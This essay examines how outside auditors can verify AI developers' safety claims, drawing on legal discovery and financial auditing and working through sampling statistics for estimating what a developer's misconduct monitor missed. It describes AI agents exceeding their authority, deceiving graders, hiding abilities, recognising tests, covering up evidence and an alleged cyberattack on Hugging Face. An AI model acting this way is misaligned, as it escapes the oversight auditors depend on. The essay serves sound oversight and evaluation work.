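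A developer can also adjust a single test until it gives a convenient answer, and may do so without being dishonest. Every test requires decisions about prompts, thresholds and scoring, and people tend to keep looking for errors until a result seems right. The international network counts tuning a test on the same data used for the reported score among the most common and serious mistakes in this work. As a rough starting point, it suggests exploring with two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of the set and keeping 20–30% for the final score.

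Keeping the final questions separate mainly stops evaluators from overstating what a model can do. But a developer that wants to show its model lacks a dangerous ability benefits from a low score, and it can get one by putting too little effort into the testing. Separating the questions doesn't prevent this, so an auditor has to ask how hard the developer tried as well as whether it kept the data apart.

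Scoring decisions can matter just as much. OpenAI gives the example of METR's test of GPT-5.4, which estimated the length of task the model could complete, measured by how long a person would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours. It fell to about 6 hours when reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task or the scoring. METR was right to make the correction visible. A developer that saw both figures before choosing a scoring rule could pick the rule that suited its claim.

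Even a developer acting in good faith may choose a method too weak to find what it is looking for. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of cybersecurity exercises that may measure skill at puzzles more than the ability to carry out an attack. It suggests that outsiders review the design of such tests, but concedes that this review can't catch errors that appear only when someone runs the tests. An auditor who is allowed to read only the developer's documents will miss those errors too.

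OpenAI's own guidance supports the critics on this point. It states that a test of an ability that falls short because of an avoidable lack of effort is "a measurement failure". If so, a developer cannot defend a weak test of a dangerous ability merely by saying that it was entitled to choose its own methods.

### What developers and institutes have said

The Frontier Model Forum's report accepts both confirmation of the developer's tests and independent testing by methods "developed and selected at the discretion of the assessor". But it leaves developers to decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them. It suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, while one near the threshold might benefit from independent methods as well. This is a reasonable way to save effort but partly circular, because the developer's own tests usually show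 how far away the threshold is. If those tests are too weak, the model will look safe enough to skip independent testing.

OpenAI says it treats independent laboratories' work as open-ended testing in which they apply their own methods. According to Reuters, it added in September 2026 that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts and disclose methods and conflicts of interest, and that assessors should control their findings. Agreeing on the scope in advance prevents the developer from shrinking the project when early results look bad and the auditor from expanding it without limit. The auditor can still choose its own methods, as METR's agreement with OpenAI shows.

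However, an auditor that is free to design its own experiments can run only those that its access allows. In October, METR proposed that people running independent experiments should ideally have access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee studying the same questions would have, including training code and the company's simulation tools (quoted in Mother Jones).

Anthropic told Reuters in October that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and decisions about what to publish. For new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while they established a working relationship. It did not say whether new firms would control their methods. New firms may most need a clear promise, since they have less of a reputation to bargain with and may not yet know what to ask for.

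The international network's guide for evaluators says they should choose tests that suit their purpose, and justify and document the choice. It doesn't say what should happen if the developer objects. It also leaves out the kinds of test involved in most of the 2026 disputes, such as tests of a monitor or of a model's tendency to deceive.

None of these statements gives the developer a right to choose the auditor's methods. The practical disagreement is about scope, access and what justifies examining the evidence behind the developer's results. Courts and accountants have dealt with similar problems for decades.

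### Search methods in American lawsuits

Before a civil trial in the United States, each side can demand relevant records from the other in a process called discovery. A large company may have to search millions of emails, and its opponent sees only what the search finds. An auditor who receives 400 flagged transcripts out of 10 million is in much the same position.

The best-known guidance on this comes from the Sedona Conference, a non-profit legal research institute. Judges often cite its principles on electronic documents. Under Principle 6, the party holding the records is "best situated" to choose the procedures, methods and technologies for preserving and producing them. The principles are not law, but they fit the federal rules, which require a reasonable search proportionate to the case.

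In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), a federal magistrate judge applied the principle even though he thought the plaintiff's preferred method was better. Pauline Hyles, who was suing the city for discrimination at work, wanted it to find relevant emails by technology-assisted review, in which people label some documents and software uses those labels to rank the rest. The city preferred keyword searches, citing cost and doubts that the two sides could cooperate on training the software.

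The judge, Andrew Peck, was a prominent supporter of technology-assisted review and agreed with Hyles that it was generally cheaper and more effective. He still refused to impose it because, in his view, the city had to conduct a reasonable search but didn't have to use the best tool available. He added that technology-assisted review might one day be so widely used that refusing it would be unreasonable, but that this was not yet true in 2016.

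Under the *Hyles* approach, an AI auditor couldn't reject a developer's monitor merely because a better one exists. The auditor would have to argue that the monitor was inadequate for the claim. Peck's last remark also matters here, because AI methods change quickly and a monitor that was reasonable when the developer chose it may be indefensible a year later.

### When courts allow questions about the search

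Lawyers call an inquiry into how the other side searched for documents "discovery on discovery". Courts usually refuse it unless the party asking has a concrete reason to think the search was deficient. Judges word the test in different ways, but many ask for an adequate factual basis. The Sedona Conference's commentary is stricter and calls for specific, tangible evidence of a material failure.

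In *Freedman v. Weatherford International* (2014), the judge denied a request for more information even though the party asking had found real errors. Shareholders suing an oil services company wanted information about the searches it had run for earlier internal investigations, so that they could compare those with its search in the lawsuit. They pointed to 18 emails that the company should have handed over but had not. The judge reasoned that a few omissions were to be expected, because the company had reviewed millions of documents and produced hundreds of thousands. The information the shareholders asked for also would not have revealed most of the missing emails.

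In *Ruiz-Bueno v. Scott* (2013), a case about a man's death in an Ohio jail, the defendants produced surprisingly few emails about the death, and their lawyers resisted explaining how they had searched. The judge ordered them to describe the search. He didn't require the other side to list missing documents or prove that more emails existed, because the small number was a reason for doubt when so many people had been involved in such a serious event.

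A court can also allow a limited check without requiring disclosure of the whole method. In *Winfield v. City of New York* (2017), a dispute about the city's affordable housing policy, the plaintiffs showed that reviewers had wrongly marked some documents as irrelevant. The judge found no basic defect in the city's software-assisted review and refused a request for more detail on how the software ranked documents. But she ordered the city to hand over a sample of the documents it had marked as irrelevant.

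The *Winfield* order would suit the developer with 10 million transcripts well. An auditor who found a few clear cases of misconduct that the monitor had missed would have a good argument for seeing a sample of the unflagged transcripts, and the developer could keep using its monitor without disclosing its design. But the plaintiffs in *Winfield* had to find errors before they could get a sample. Whether an AI auditor should have to do the same depends on how closely an audit resembles litigation in other respects.

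### Criticism of the principle

The main criticism of Principle 6 is that being best placed to search well doesn't give a party a reason to do so. A defendant usually hopes that damaging emails stay hidden. In *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (2022), Neel Guha, Peter Henderson and Diego Zambrano describe how technology-assisted review can go wrong through mistakes or deliberate abuse, for example if lawyers mislabel the documents that train the software. They conclude that courts can prevent much of this with the right checks. This is a reason to scrutinize the results more, but not necessarily to let the opponent choose the software.

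Honest searchers also misjudge their own work. In a 1985 study, David Blair and M. E. Maron had lawyers search about 40,000 documents from a real lawsuit until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, they had found only about 20%. The search technology is now very old, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to how modern tools perform. But the lawyers greatly overestimated how much they had found, even though they knew the case well and wanted to find the documents.

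Requiring a concrete showing makes both problems worse, because the best evidence of a bad search is in the documents it missed, which only the other side has. Courts soften the rule by accepting indirect signs, such as the suspiciously small number of emails in the Ohio case.

### Where the comparison with lawsuits fails

Deferring to a party's choice of methods is safer in court than in an AI audit because courts have other safeguards. A lawyer who signs a response to a request for records certifies that it follows a reasonable inquiry, and a judge can punish a false certification. The opponent has a strong interest in finding gaps, and can question witnesses under oath and demand the same emails from third parties. A private AI auditor typically has no judge to turn to and no power to question anyone under oath, and the developer may be its only source of transcripts.

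A developer that publishes a safety claim is asking people to rely on it, whereas a defendant in discovery is answering someone else's accusation and may say as little as the rules allow. It is therefore fair to expect the developer to show that its search was good enough to support the claim, even if the auditor has not found a fault. If the developer finds this too burdensome, it can make a narrower claim, such as that its monitor flagged 400 cases, without stating how many cases there were in total.

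Discovery also mostly involves finding records that already exist. It is therefore a fairly good analogy for auditing claims about what agents did, but a poor one for claims about what a model can do, because the developer's tests create that evidence. Emails that a weak keyword search misses are still on the server for someone to find later, but if the developer never runs a demanding test of a dangerous ability, there may be no record of that ability at all.

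An AI auditor can reasonably follow *Hyles* and let the developer keep its own search method if that method is adequate. The auditor has much less reason to accept that it must show a deficiency before it can check anything. Baseline access should include a modest sample of the unflagged transcripts, and the auditor could be required to show a specific deficiency only for more burdensome demands, such as a complete new search.

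### How financial auditing divides the choice

Financial auditing explicitly separates the two choices. A company's management designs its internal controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors in its accounts. One company may require two signatures on every large payment, while another uses software that blocks unusual payments. American securities rules also give managers considerable freedom in how they assess whether these controls work.

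The auditor chooses its own procedures for testing the company's accounts and controls, though it doesn't redesign the controls. It decides which payments to trace and which warehouses to visit. When it writes to the company's customers to confirm what they owe, it must keep control of the letters and replies so that the company can't alter them. American law also forbids a company's directors and officers to mislead or coerce the auditor.

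Auditing standards also require auditors to make some of their procedures unpredictable, for instance by visiting a warehouse without notice or checking an account that would normally be too small to matter. Similarly, an AI auditor could add to the transcripts read by the developer's monitor examples of misconduct that the developer has not seen, or test a model on an unannounced topic.

The auditor can also rely on tests and other work by the company's internal auditors if they are competent and sufficiently objective, but it has to do more of the work itself where the risk of error is high. This rule would suit AI better than trusting all of the developer's tests or none of them. An AI auditor might accept the developer's figures on how often a model makes spelling mistakes, but run its own test of whether the model can help with a cyberattack.

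Auditors' freedom to choose their methods is also limited, largely because of what happened when they had more of it. In 1938, investigators discovered that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had reported about $19 million in inventory and customer debts that didn't exist. Its auditors had not inspected the inventory or written to the customers, and customary practice did not require them to. The profession soon made both checks standard. Independent auditors can all overlook the same problem, so a minimum set of procedures is useful even when nobody is interfering with their work. AI auditors do not yet have such an established minimum for most claims, though AEF-1 sets some conditions for their work.

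### Where the comparison with accounting fails

A financial auditor can often check a company's figures against evidence that the company doesn't control. If a company says it has $10 million in the bank, the auditor can ask the bank. No outside party can confirm whether a developer's agents deceived anyone, unless the deception reached outsiders, as it did at Hugging Face. An AI auditor usually has to check the developer's evidence against other evidence from the same developer, often on the developer's own computers.

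Accountants also have detailed rules about what counts as revenue or a debt, so two auditors who see the same invoice will usually classify it the same way. Two AI auditors could read the same transcript and disagree about whether an agent exceeded its authority. If the developer defines what counts as exceeding authority, that definition may affect the result more than any choice of search method. An auditor therefore needs to be free to apply its own definition to a sample and report how much the number of cases changes.

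Unlike medicines in an audited warehouse, a model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Unannounced tests help prevent staff from preparing for a visit, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested.

Finally, a listed company needs an audit opinion, so an auditor who can't do the necessary work has leverage because it can withhold that opinion. In 2026, an AI developer could release a model without an auditor's opinion and face no comparable penalty. Copying the accountants' division of methods would therefore give AI auditors the right role without the leverage they need to perform it effectively.

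### When a state sues the developer

A lawsuit can take away much of a developer's control over its records. On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its four assessors, California sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The state alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, and is asking the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and impose financial penalties (TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*).

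The suit challenges how OpenAI chose to test its models. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general's office blames the attack on OpenAI's decision to test models it knew to be dangerous in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment". A year earlier, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, had been more deferential about how to make ChatGPT safer for children. "We leave it to them for the how", he said in The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025), adding that his office cared about the outcome. These positions are compatible, because a regulator can let a company choose its method and still hold it responsible when that method fails badly.

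Before suing OpenAI, California sought records through an investigative subpoena, which Attorney General Rob Bonta's office served in September. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI replied with a little public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but did not answer detailed questions about those incidents. OpenAI says in NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that every major AI developer has faced the same problem.

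If the case goes ahead, the state can use discovery to demand records about the 80 incidents. California has its own discovery rules, so *Hyles* and the other federal decisions don't bind the judge, though they may be persuasive. California's rules let a party ask to inspect, copy, test or sample electronic information, so the state could argue for tests on a model as well as copies of transcripts. OpenAI could object that this would be too burdensome or would expose trade secrets. The judge would decide, and could order OpenAI to search again if its first search was inadequate.

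The gap between 80 admitted incidents and a handful of public ones might help the state make that argument. In the Ohio jail case, the judge similarly had reason to expect more emails than the defendants produced. If OpenAI handed over detailed records of only ten incidents, the state would have a concrete reason to ask how the company had searched for the rest.

Apollo, METR and the other assessors do not gain these powers from the lawsuit, because they are not parties to it. A private auditor can't use discovery merely because it doubts a safety claim. The assessors may learn something from documents that become public during the case, but the court could keep the most sensitive ones confidential.

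## How an auditor checks a developer's search without repeating it

An auditor can find out how good a developer's search was without repeating it. This is useful because a private auditor can't order a developer to search its records again, and reading all 10 million transcripts in the hypothetical case would take more than 80 years. The auditor can read a random sample of the records the search didn't flag, plant known cases to see whether the search finds them, or run a different search on the same records. If the claim is about what a model can do, the auditor can repeat some of the developer's tests with more effort.

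These checks all require records or a model. An auditor with only the developer's write-up can criticise the reasoning but can't measure what the search missed. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report.

### Recall and elusion

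Suppose the monitor in the hypothetical case flagged 2,000 of the 10 million transcripts. The developer's staff read these, confirmed 400 as cases of an agent exceeding its authority, and dismissed the other 1,600 as false alarms. One flag in five was therefore correct, but this doesn't tell the auditor how many cases the monitor missed. Two other measures do:

recall = real cases the search found / all real cases

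elusion rate = real cases among the unflagged transcripts / all unflagged transcripts

An auditor can't calculate recall directly, because nobody knows the total number of real cases. It can estimate the elusion rate by reading a random sample of unflagged transcripts, and use that rate to estimate recall. The judge in *Winfield* ordered a similar check.

### Sampling what the monitor passed over

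Say the auditor draws 3,000 of the 9,998,000 unflagged transcripts at random and finds 3 real cases. The estimated elusion rate is 0.1%, which sounds small. But there are so many unflagged transcripts that it implies about 10,000 missed cases:

missed cases ≈ 9,998,000 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

recall ≈ 400 / (400 + 10,000) ≈ 4%

The true number of cases would be about 26 times the number the developer reported.

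With only three cases to extrapolate from, the auditor can't give a precise number. The 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%, so the monitor may have missed anywhere from 2,100 to 29,000 cases, and its recall may be anywhere from 16% down to 1.4%. But after only 50 hours of reading, at one minute per transcript, the auditor can say with some confidence that the monitor missed most of the cases.

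A sample with no cases is harder to interpret. If a share *p* of the unflagged transcripts are real cases, the chance that *n* random draws contain none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the "rule of three". If the real share were higher than that, fewer than 5% of such samples would contain no cases.

If all 3,000 draws are clean, the limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The search could still have missed as many as 10,000 cases, the same number the auditor estimated after finding three. The table shows how much more the auditor would have to read to support a strong claim.

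| Result of the sample | Reading time | Missed cases | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cases in 3,000 | 50 hours | About 10,000 (2,100 to 29,000) | About 4% (1.4% to 16%) |
| None in 3,000 | 50 hours | Up to 10,000 | At least 4% |
| None in 30,000 | 500 hours | Up to 1,000 | At least 29% |
| None in 300,000 | 5,000 hours | Up to 100 | At least 80% |

An auditor can expose a bad search with fairly little reading, but putting an upper limit of 100 on the missed cases would take about 300,000 clean draws, or two and a half years of one person's time. A developer that wants to claim high recall for rare misconduct should expect to pay for a lot of reading.

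The developer in this case also claimed that all 400 cases were minor. If the three cases in the sample were minor too, that would support the claim only very weakly, because up to 63% of the missed cases could still be serious (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). Random sampling is also a poor way to find the worst example, although it is good for estimating how common something is. If the archive contained only one catastrophic transcript, a sample of 3,000 would have a 0.03% chance of including it.

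Sampling also can't reveal sessions that the developer never logged or the original contents of records that an agent altered. METR argued in October 2026 that as AI systems begin to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, companies should treat the tools that record their activity as critical to security. The auditor should draw the sample itself, from a complete numbered list that the developer has fixed in advance, so that nobody can remove an awkward transcript after seeing which numbers were drawn. Sampling can also miss misconduct that is spread over many transcripts. If ten agents each do a harmless-looking part of a forbidden task, an auditor who reads only one of their transcripts may find nothing wrong.

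The auditor should also check the 1,600 dismissed flags, which takes much less effort. If the auditor reads 300 of them at random and agrees with every dismissal, the rule of three gives an upper bound on wrong dismissals of about 1%, or 16 cases.

### When the readers make mistakes

The arithmetic so far assumes that the auditor's readers recognise every real case they see. Tired people reading their two-hundredth transcript of the day don't. If readers recognise only a certain share of real cases, the auditor should divide by that share:

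corrected elusion rate = observed rate / share of real cases the readers recognise

The auditor can estimate this share by secretly adding known cases to the reading pile. If the readers catch 60% of the known cases, the 3 cases they found imply about 5, and the estimate of missed cases rises from 10,000 to about 16,700. A sample of 3,000 in which they find no cases is then equivalent to 1,800 perfect readings, so it also can't rule out up to 16,700 missed cases. To lower that limit to 100, the auditor would need 500,000 draws with no cases found, instead of 300,000.

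Recall may change less than these figures suggest. If the developer's staff also missed 40% of the real cases among the flagged transcripts, those transcripts contain about 667 real cases rather than the 400 confirmed. Recall is still about 4%, because both counts used to calculate it were too low by the same proportion.

False alarms can do more damage when real cases are this rare. A reader who wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 1,000 would report about three missed cases in a sample of 3,000, even if the monitor had missed none. A second and third reader can easily catch these errors because they need to check only those three transcripts. The developer should also be able to challenge the flags.

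### Reading the suspicious transcripts first

An auditor can find more cases per hour by concentrating on transcripts that look suspicious. Many monitors score every transcript and flag those above a threshold, so an auditor can easily pick out those that scored just below it. Suppose 98,000 unflagged transcripts are in this borderline group and 9.9 million scored much lower. The auditor reads 1,500 from each group and finds 45 real cases in the borderline group and none in the other.

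It would be a serious mistake to treat this as 45 cases in 3,000, which would imply about 150,000 missed cases. The auditor deliberately looked where cases were likely, so it has to weight each group by its size:

missed cases ≈ (45/1,500 × 98,000) + (0/1,500 × 9,900,000) = 2,940

This design gives the auditor 45 examples, whereas a simple random sample gave it three. The examples may show that the monitor regularly misses one kind of misconduct, and that a lower threshold would have caught much of it. However, the auditor has now read only 1,500 transcripts from the much larger group, so by the rule of three that group could still contain up to 19,800 cases. Finding a single case there would have added 6,600 to the estimate. Developers and auditors who quote results from an enriched sample should therefore give the size of each group and the number of transcripts read from it, so that others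 can redo the weighting.

### Planting known cases

A random sample is inefficient because almost none of its transcripts contain misconduct. The auditor can instead plant known cases of misconduct among the transcripts and count how many the monitor flags. If the monitor flags 90 of 100 planted cases, its estimated recall for cases of that kind is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 82% to 95%. Reading 100 transcripts would take less than two hours, but writing convincing ones takes far longer.

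To plant test cases, the auditor needs permission to add transcripts to the monitor's input or to run the monitor on a copy of the archive. The staff who review the flags shouldn't know which cases are planted, because their decisions are part of the developer's search. A monitor that flags 90 planted cases is of little use if the reviewers dismiss 60 of them. Someone outside the review team needs a list of the planted cases so that the developer doesn't investigate an incident that never happened.

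This method measures recall only for the kinds of misconduct the auditor thought of. Plants adapted from the developer's 400 confirmed cases will overstate recall, because the monitor is already known to find cases like those, even though they are realistic and readily available. Cases that came to light some other way are better models, such as those revealed by an employee's report or a customer's complaint, or the three found in the random sample.

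Planted cases and a random sample can give very different estimates of a monitor's recall. If the monitor finds 90% of the planted cases but the sample implies a recall of 4%, the most likely explanation is that the planted cases are easier to spot than real misconduct. The sample is better evidence for the claim about how many cases there were, because it consists of what the agents actually did. The planted cases are still useful for finding out which kinds of case the monitor can detect at all.

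Researchers have also used planted cases to test auditors. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) describes an experiment in which four teams tried to find an objective concealed in a model. If an auditor misses a planted objective, its report that a real model has none deserves little trust.

### Running a second search

The auditor can also run its own monitor over the same transcripts and compare the results. Suppose this second search leads to 300 confirmed cases, of which the developer had found only 12. The developer's monitor caught 12 of 300 cases that the auditor found independently, which suggests a recall of 4%. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch:

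total cases ≈ (first search × second search) / found by both = (400 × 300) / 12 = 10,000

The estimate is reliable only if the two searches are independent, meaning that a case the first search found is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. In practice, both will tend to find the blatant cases and miss the subtle ones. If they shared 200 cases instead of 12, the formula would give a total of 600 and a recall of 67%. It would give the same figures even if there were 10,000 more cases that neither monitor could recognise. The estimate therefore usually overstates recall, and an auditor should treat the estimated total as a minimum.

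An auditor can reduce the problem by searching as differently from the developer as possible. If the developer's monitor is a language model that reads the agents' written reasoning, the auditor might look at the commands the agents ran, or start from unusual network traffic and work back to the transcripts. Using another copy of the developer's model with a new prompt would add much less.

The auditor and the developer may also define misconduct differently. The developer's staff may have seen some of the 288 cases that only the auditor flagged, and dismissed them because they thought the agent had implicit permission. The auditor should list those cases separately from the ones the monitor missed, because the developer could reasonably dispute them but would find the missed cases much harder to explain.

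How far the auditor can generalise depends on which transcripts it gets. If OpenAI picks the transcripts Transluce reads, Transluce can still show that OpenAI's tests missed particular problems, but it can't estimate how many problems there are across all the runs.

### Repeating ability tests with more effort

If a developer claims that its model can't do something, there may be no archive to sample, because the developer's tests are the search. Suppose it asked the model to carry out a certain cyberattack 20 times, and the model failed every time. The highest success rate per attempt that remains plausible, at 95% confidence, is:

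1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

The rule of three gives 15%, which is slightly too high because the approximation works best for large samples. An attacker with a 14% chance per attempt would be more likely than not to succeed within five attempts. The developer would need about 300 failures to lower the limit to 1%.

An auditor who reads the failed attempts may find that even the 14% limit is too low. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking transcripts of failed runs for misread instructions, formatting errors and subtle refusals. If the model refused or ran into a broken tool in 12 of the 20 attempts, only 8 tested its ability. Eight failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 31%.

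More attempts of the same kind won't make up for a weak set-up. In the UK institute's cyber tests, for example, the size of the token budget made a large difference. An auditor can check whether the developer tried hard enough without repeating every test. It can choose a few tasks on which a better result would change the conclusion, and run them with larger and larger budgets. If the model's score stops rising well before the largest budget, more of the same effort probably won't help. If the score is still rising at that point, the developer can claim only that the model failed within the budget it tried.

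The auditor should first reproduce at least one of the developer's results with the developer's own settings. Otherwise it won't know whether a difference comes from better elicitation or from how the model is running. As examples of the second, the international network gives a shorter context and weights stored less precisely to save memory. Small differences can also be due to chance, because a model's answers may vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Once the auditor has reproduced a result, it can change one thing at a time. The auditor will save a lot of work if the developer has recorded which settings it tried and why it discarded them.

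Planted cases can test elicitation too. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to elicit it without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered the ability fully. However, the researchers had installed the lock themselves, and an ability that a model hides strategically, without having been trained to hide it, may be harder to recover.

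Fine-tuning results can also be hard to interpret. If a model succeeds only after the auditor has trained it on similar tasks, the auditor may have taught it the ability. This objection is strong when the claim is about what customers can do with a product they can't retrain, and weak when people could steal or download the weights and do the same training. The auditor and the developer should agree which of these cases the claim covers before the auditor starts, because there is always something more that nobody has tried.

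### How far AI judges can replace human readers

Reading 300,000 transcripts would take a person 5,000 hours, so auditors will want to give most of the work to a language model. If the model wrongly flags 1% of innocent transcripts, people would have to read only about 3,000, which would take 50 hours.

But the auditor then has to know how many real cases the judge misses. The auditor can plant some cases, but this tests the judge only on familiar kinds of misconduct. It can also have people read a random sample of what the judge passed over, but the rule of three applies again, so even if they find no misconduct in 3,000 readings, the rate in that material could still be as high as 0.1%. An AI judge makes cases much easier to find, but it can't by itself show that few remain.

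Common measures of reliability can hide this. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human raters about which of two chatbot answers was better in 85% of cases, excluding ties, while the raters agreed with each other in 81%. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, but picking the better of two answers is very different from noticing one unauthorised command in a long record of an agent's work. Also, when only one transcript in 1,000 contains misconduct, a judge that never flags anything agrees with human readers 99.9% of the time. An auditor should therefore report separately how many real cases the judge caught and how many innocent transcripts it flagged.

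The Hugging Face investigators had trouble with their AI readers, which is another reason for caution. Besides checking judges against human labels, the international network suggests using several judges and measuring how often they agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if the judges are similar models, because they may make the same mistakes.

The network also mentions prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that combines a large number of AI labels with a small number of human ones. The judge labels everything, people label a random subset, and the auditor uses the difference between them on that subset to correct the judge's overall rate. Suppose the judge marks 0.30% of 300,000 transcripts as misconduct. On 3,000 of these that people also read, the judge marked 9 and the people found 3:

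corrected rate = 0.30% + (3 − 9)/3,000 = 0.10%

This gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone when the judge mostly agrees with them. In this example the two often disagree, so the auditor gains little precision but avoids reporting a rate three times too high.

### When a model recognises a test

Extra attempts will not help if the model recognises the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing, and a human baseline scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents than on ordinary chats, which is a problem for auditors because many of the most worrying claims are about agents.

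Tests can make a model look less safe than it is in real use, even though one might expect models to behave better when they know they are being watched. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, reports that models with high rates of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about the test and what the evaluator wants, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The company's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what a model thinks the test is for. For example, a model that believes it is being tested for persistence might push past a warning that it would obey in ordinary work.

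An auditor therefore doesn't know which way test awareness skews the results, so it can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin. But OpenAI also found that models that did better in the test tended to do better in real use. If this holds more widely, such tests are more useful for comparing the safety of two models than for estimating how often either will misbehave. A developer could use them to support a claim that its model ignores fewer warnings than the last one, but hardly a claim that it ignores one warning in 1,000.

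Auditors often look in the chain of thought for signs that a model knows it is being tested, as Apollo Research did with GPT-5.5. The international network cautions that a model may recognise a test without writing that it does, and that researchers don't yet know how to measure this. OpenAI notes that a newer model may easily recognise that an environment is artificial even if it seemed realistic to an older model. An auditor that reuses last year's scenarios should first check how often the new model remarks that they seem artificial.

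Records of ordinary work largely avoid the problem, which is another reason to prefer them for claims about conduct, though a model can still wrongly suspect a test during real work. Planted transcripts can have a similar problem. A monitor that is itself a language model may treat an artificial-looking transcript as an exercise, so the auditor should compare how it scores planted and genuine transcripts of the same kind.

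Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether models do well on companies' alignment tests merely because they were trained to pass them. Running the same tests again can't settle this, so the auditor needs to run new tests or examine how the model was trained.

### Searching a training run

Apollo Research argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *we need 3rd party training run assessments*, proposes that outsiders examine how a model was trained, including intermediate checkpoints, rollouts, the tasks and rewards used in reinforcement learning, and how the developer responded to warning signs. The essay argues that this can be better than final tests at detecting scheming, in which a model covertly pursues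 goals its developer didn't intend. One reason to think so is that a model may show a bad habit openly in early rollouts but learn to hide it by the end of training.

OpenAI's agreement with METR allows such a search of one training run. The agreement is a reduced version of the alignment assessment that METR proposed in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR also proposed on 14 October that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication of assessments, and openness about limits on access and redactions. Private interviews would help with the search because the engineers who ran the training probably remember which weeks went badly, and an auditor who learns this early can read the rollouts from those weeks first.

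Because METR can choose its own searches and experiments within that run, the methods already described would fit into its plan at several points.

OpenAI tracks how often its monitors flag misaligned behaviour as training goes on. In a hypothetical run, staff might confirm 500 flagged cases in the first million rollouts and only 50 in the last million. The model may have improved, or it may have moved to kinds of misbehaviour that the monitors miss. METR could read 3,000 unflagged rollouts from each period. If it found 3 real cases in each sample, it would estimate about 1,000 missed cases in each period. Total misbehaviour would then have fallen by only 30%, from about 1,500 cases to 1,050, while flagged cases fell by 90%. With so few cases in the samples, METR couldn't be sure of the size of the drop, but it would have good reason to read more of the late rollouts.

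To find the cause, METR could take a rollout in which the model deceived its grader, go back to the moment before the deception, and run several checkpoints from there, 100 times each. If an early checkpoint never deceives the grader, its rate is probably below 3%. If a later one does so 20 times, something in the training between them made the behaviour more likely, and METR can look at which tasks rewarded it. METR would need the training environment as well as the checkpoints, because a rollout often depends on tools, files and other agents that no longer exist after the run ends.

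METR is free to set its own priorities under this plan, whereas Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) has the auditor start from the developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one. Starting from claims keeps the auditor focused and makes it clear when the work is finished. Cotra objects that companies don't usually make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. An open search is better suited to problems that nobody has made a claim about, but it has no obvious end. Readers can judge a finding of no problems only if the auditor reports how many rollouts it read, how it chose them and how many planted cases it caught.

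## What counts as a specific deficiency

Checking a developer's search often leaves the auditor with a question it can't answer from the records it has. It then has to ask for more, and the developer will want to know why. The European Commission can evaluate a model for compliance once the developer's information proves insufficient, and American judges usually want a concrete reason before they let one side examine the other's search, but neither rule tells an AI auditor what it would have to show. The test below is a synthesis of such rules and of how auditors and developers worked together in 2025 and 2026. No law or standard states it in this form. An auditor making a further demand should:

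1. name the gap or error in the developer's evidence;
2. show that it could change whether the evidence supports the claim;
3. ask for the least intrusive step that would close it.

Under the "could change" standard, an auditor doesn't have to prove that the claim is false, but must show more than that a document is missing. Suppose the developer with 10 million transcripts left out another 100,000 sessions from one fortnight. At the reported rate of one case in 25,000, these would contain about four more cases of an agent exceeding its authority. Unless something unusual happened in that fortnight, four more cases hardly matter to a total of 400. But the developer also claimed that every case was minor, and one serious case among the four would make that false. The same gap can therefore justify a demand under one claim but not under another.

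Even the least intrusive step must be enough to answer the auditor's question. For the missing fortnight, the auditor could ask why the sessions were absent and then run the existing monitor over them, which reveals nothing new about the company's technology. The test makes sense only for demands that take substantial time or expose secrets, so an auditor shouldn't have to meet it before asking an engineer what a column heading means.

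### Seven kinds of deficiency

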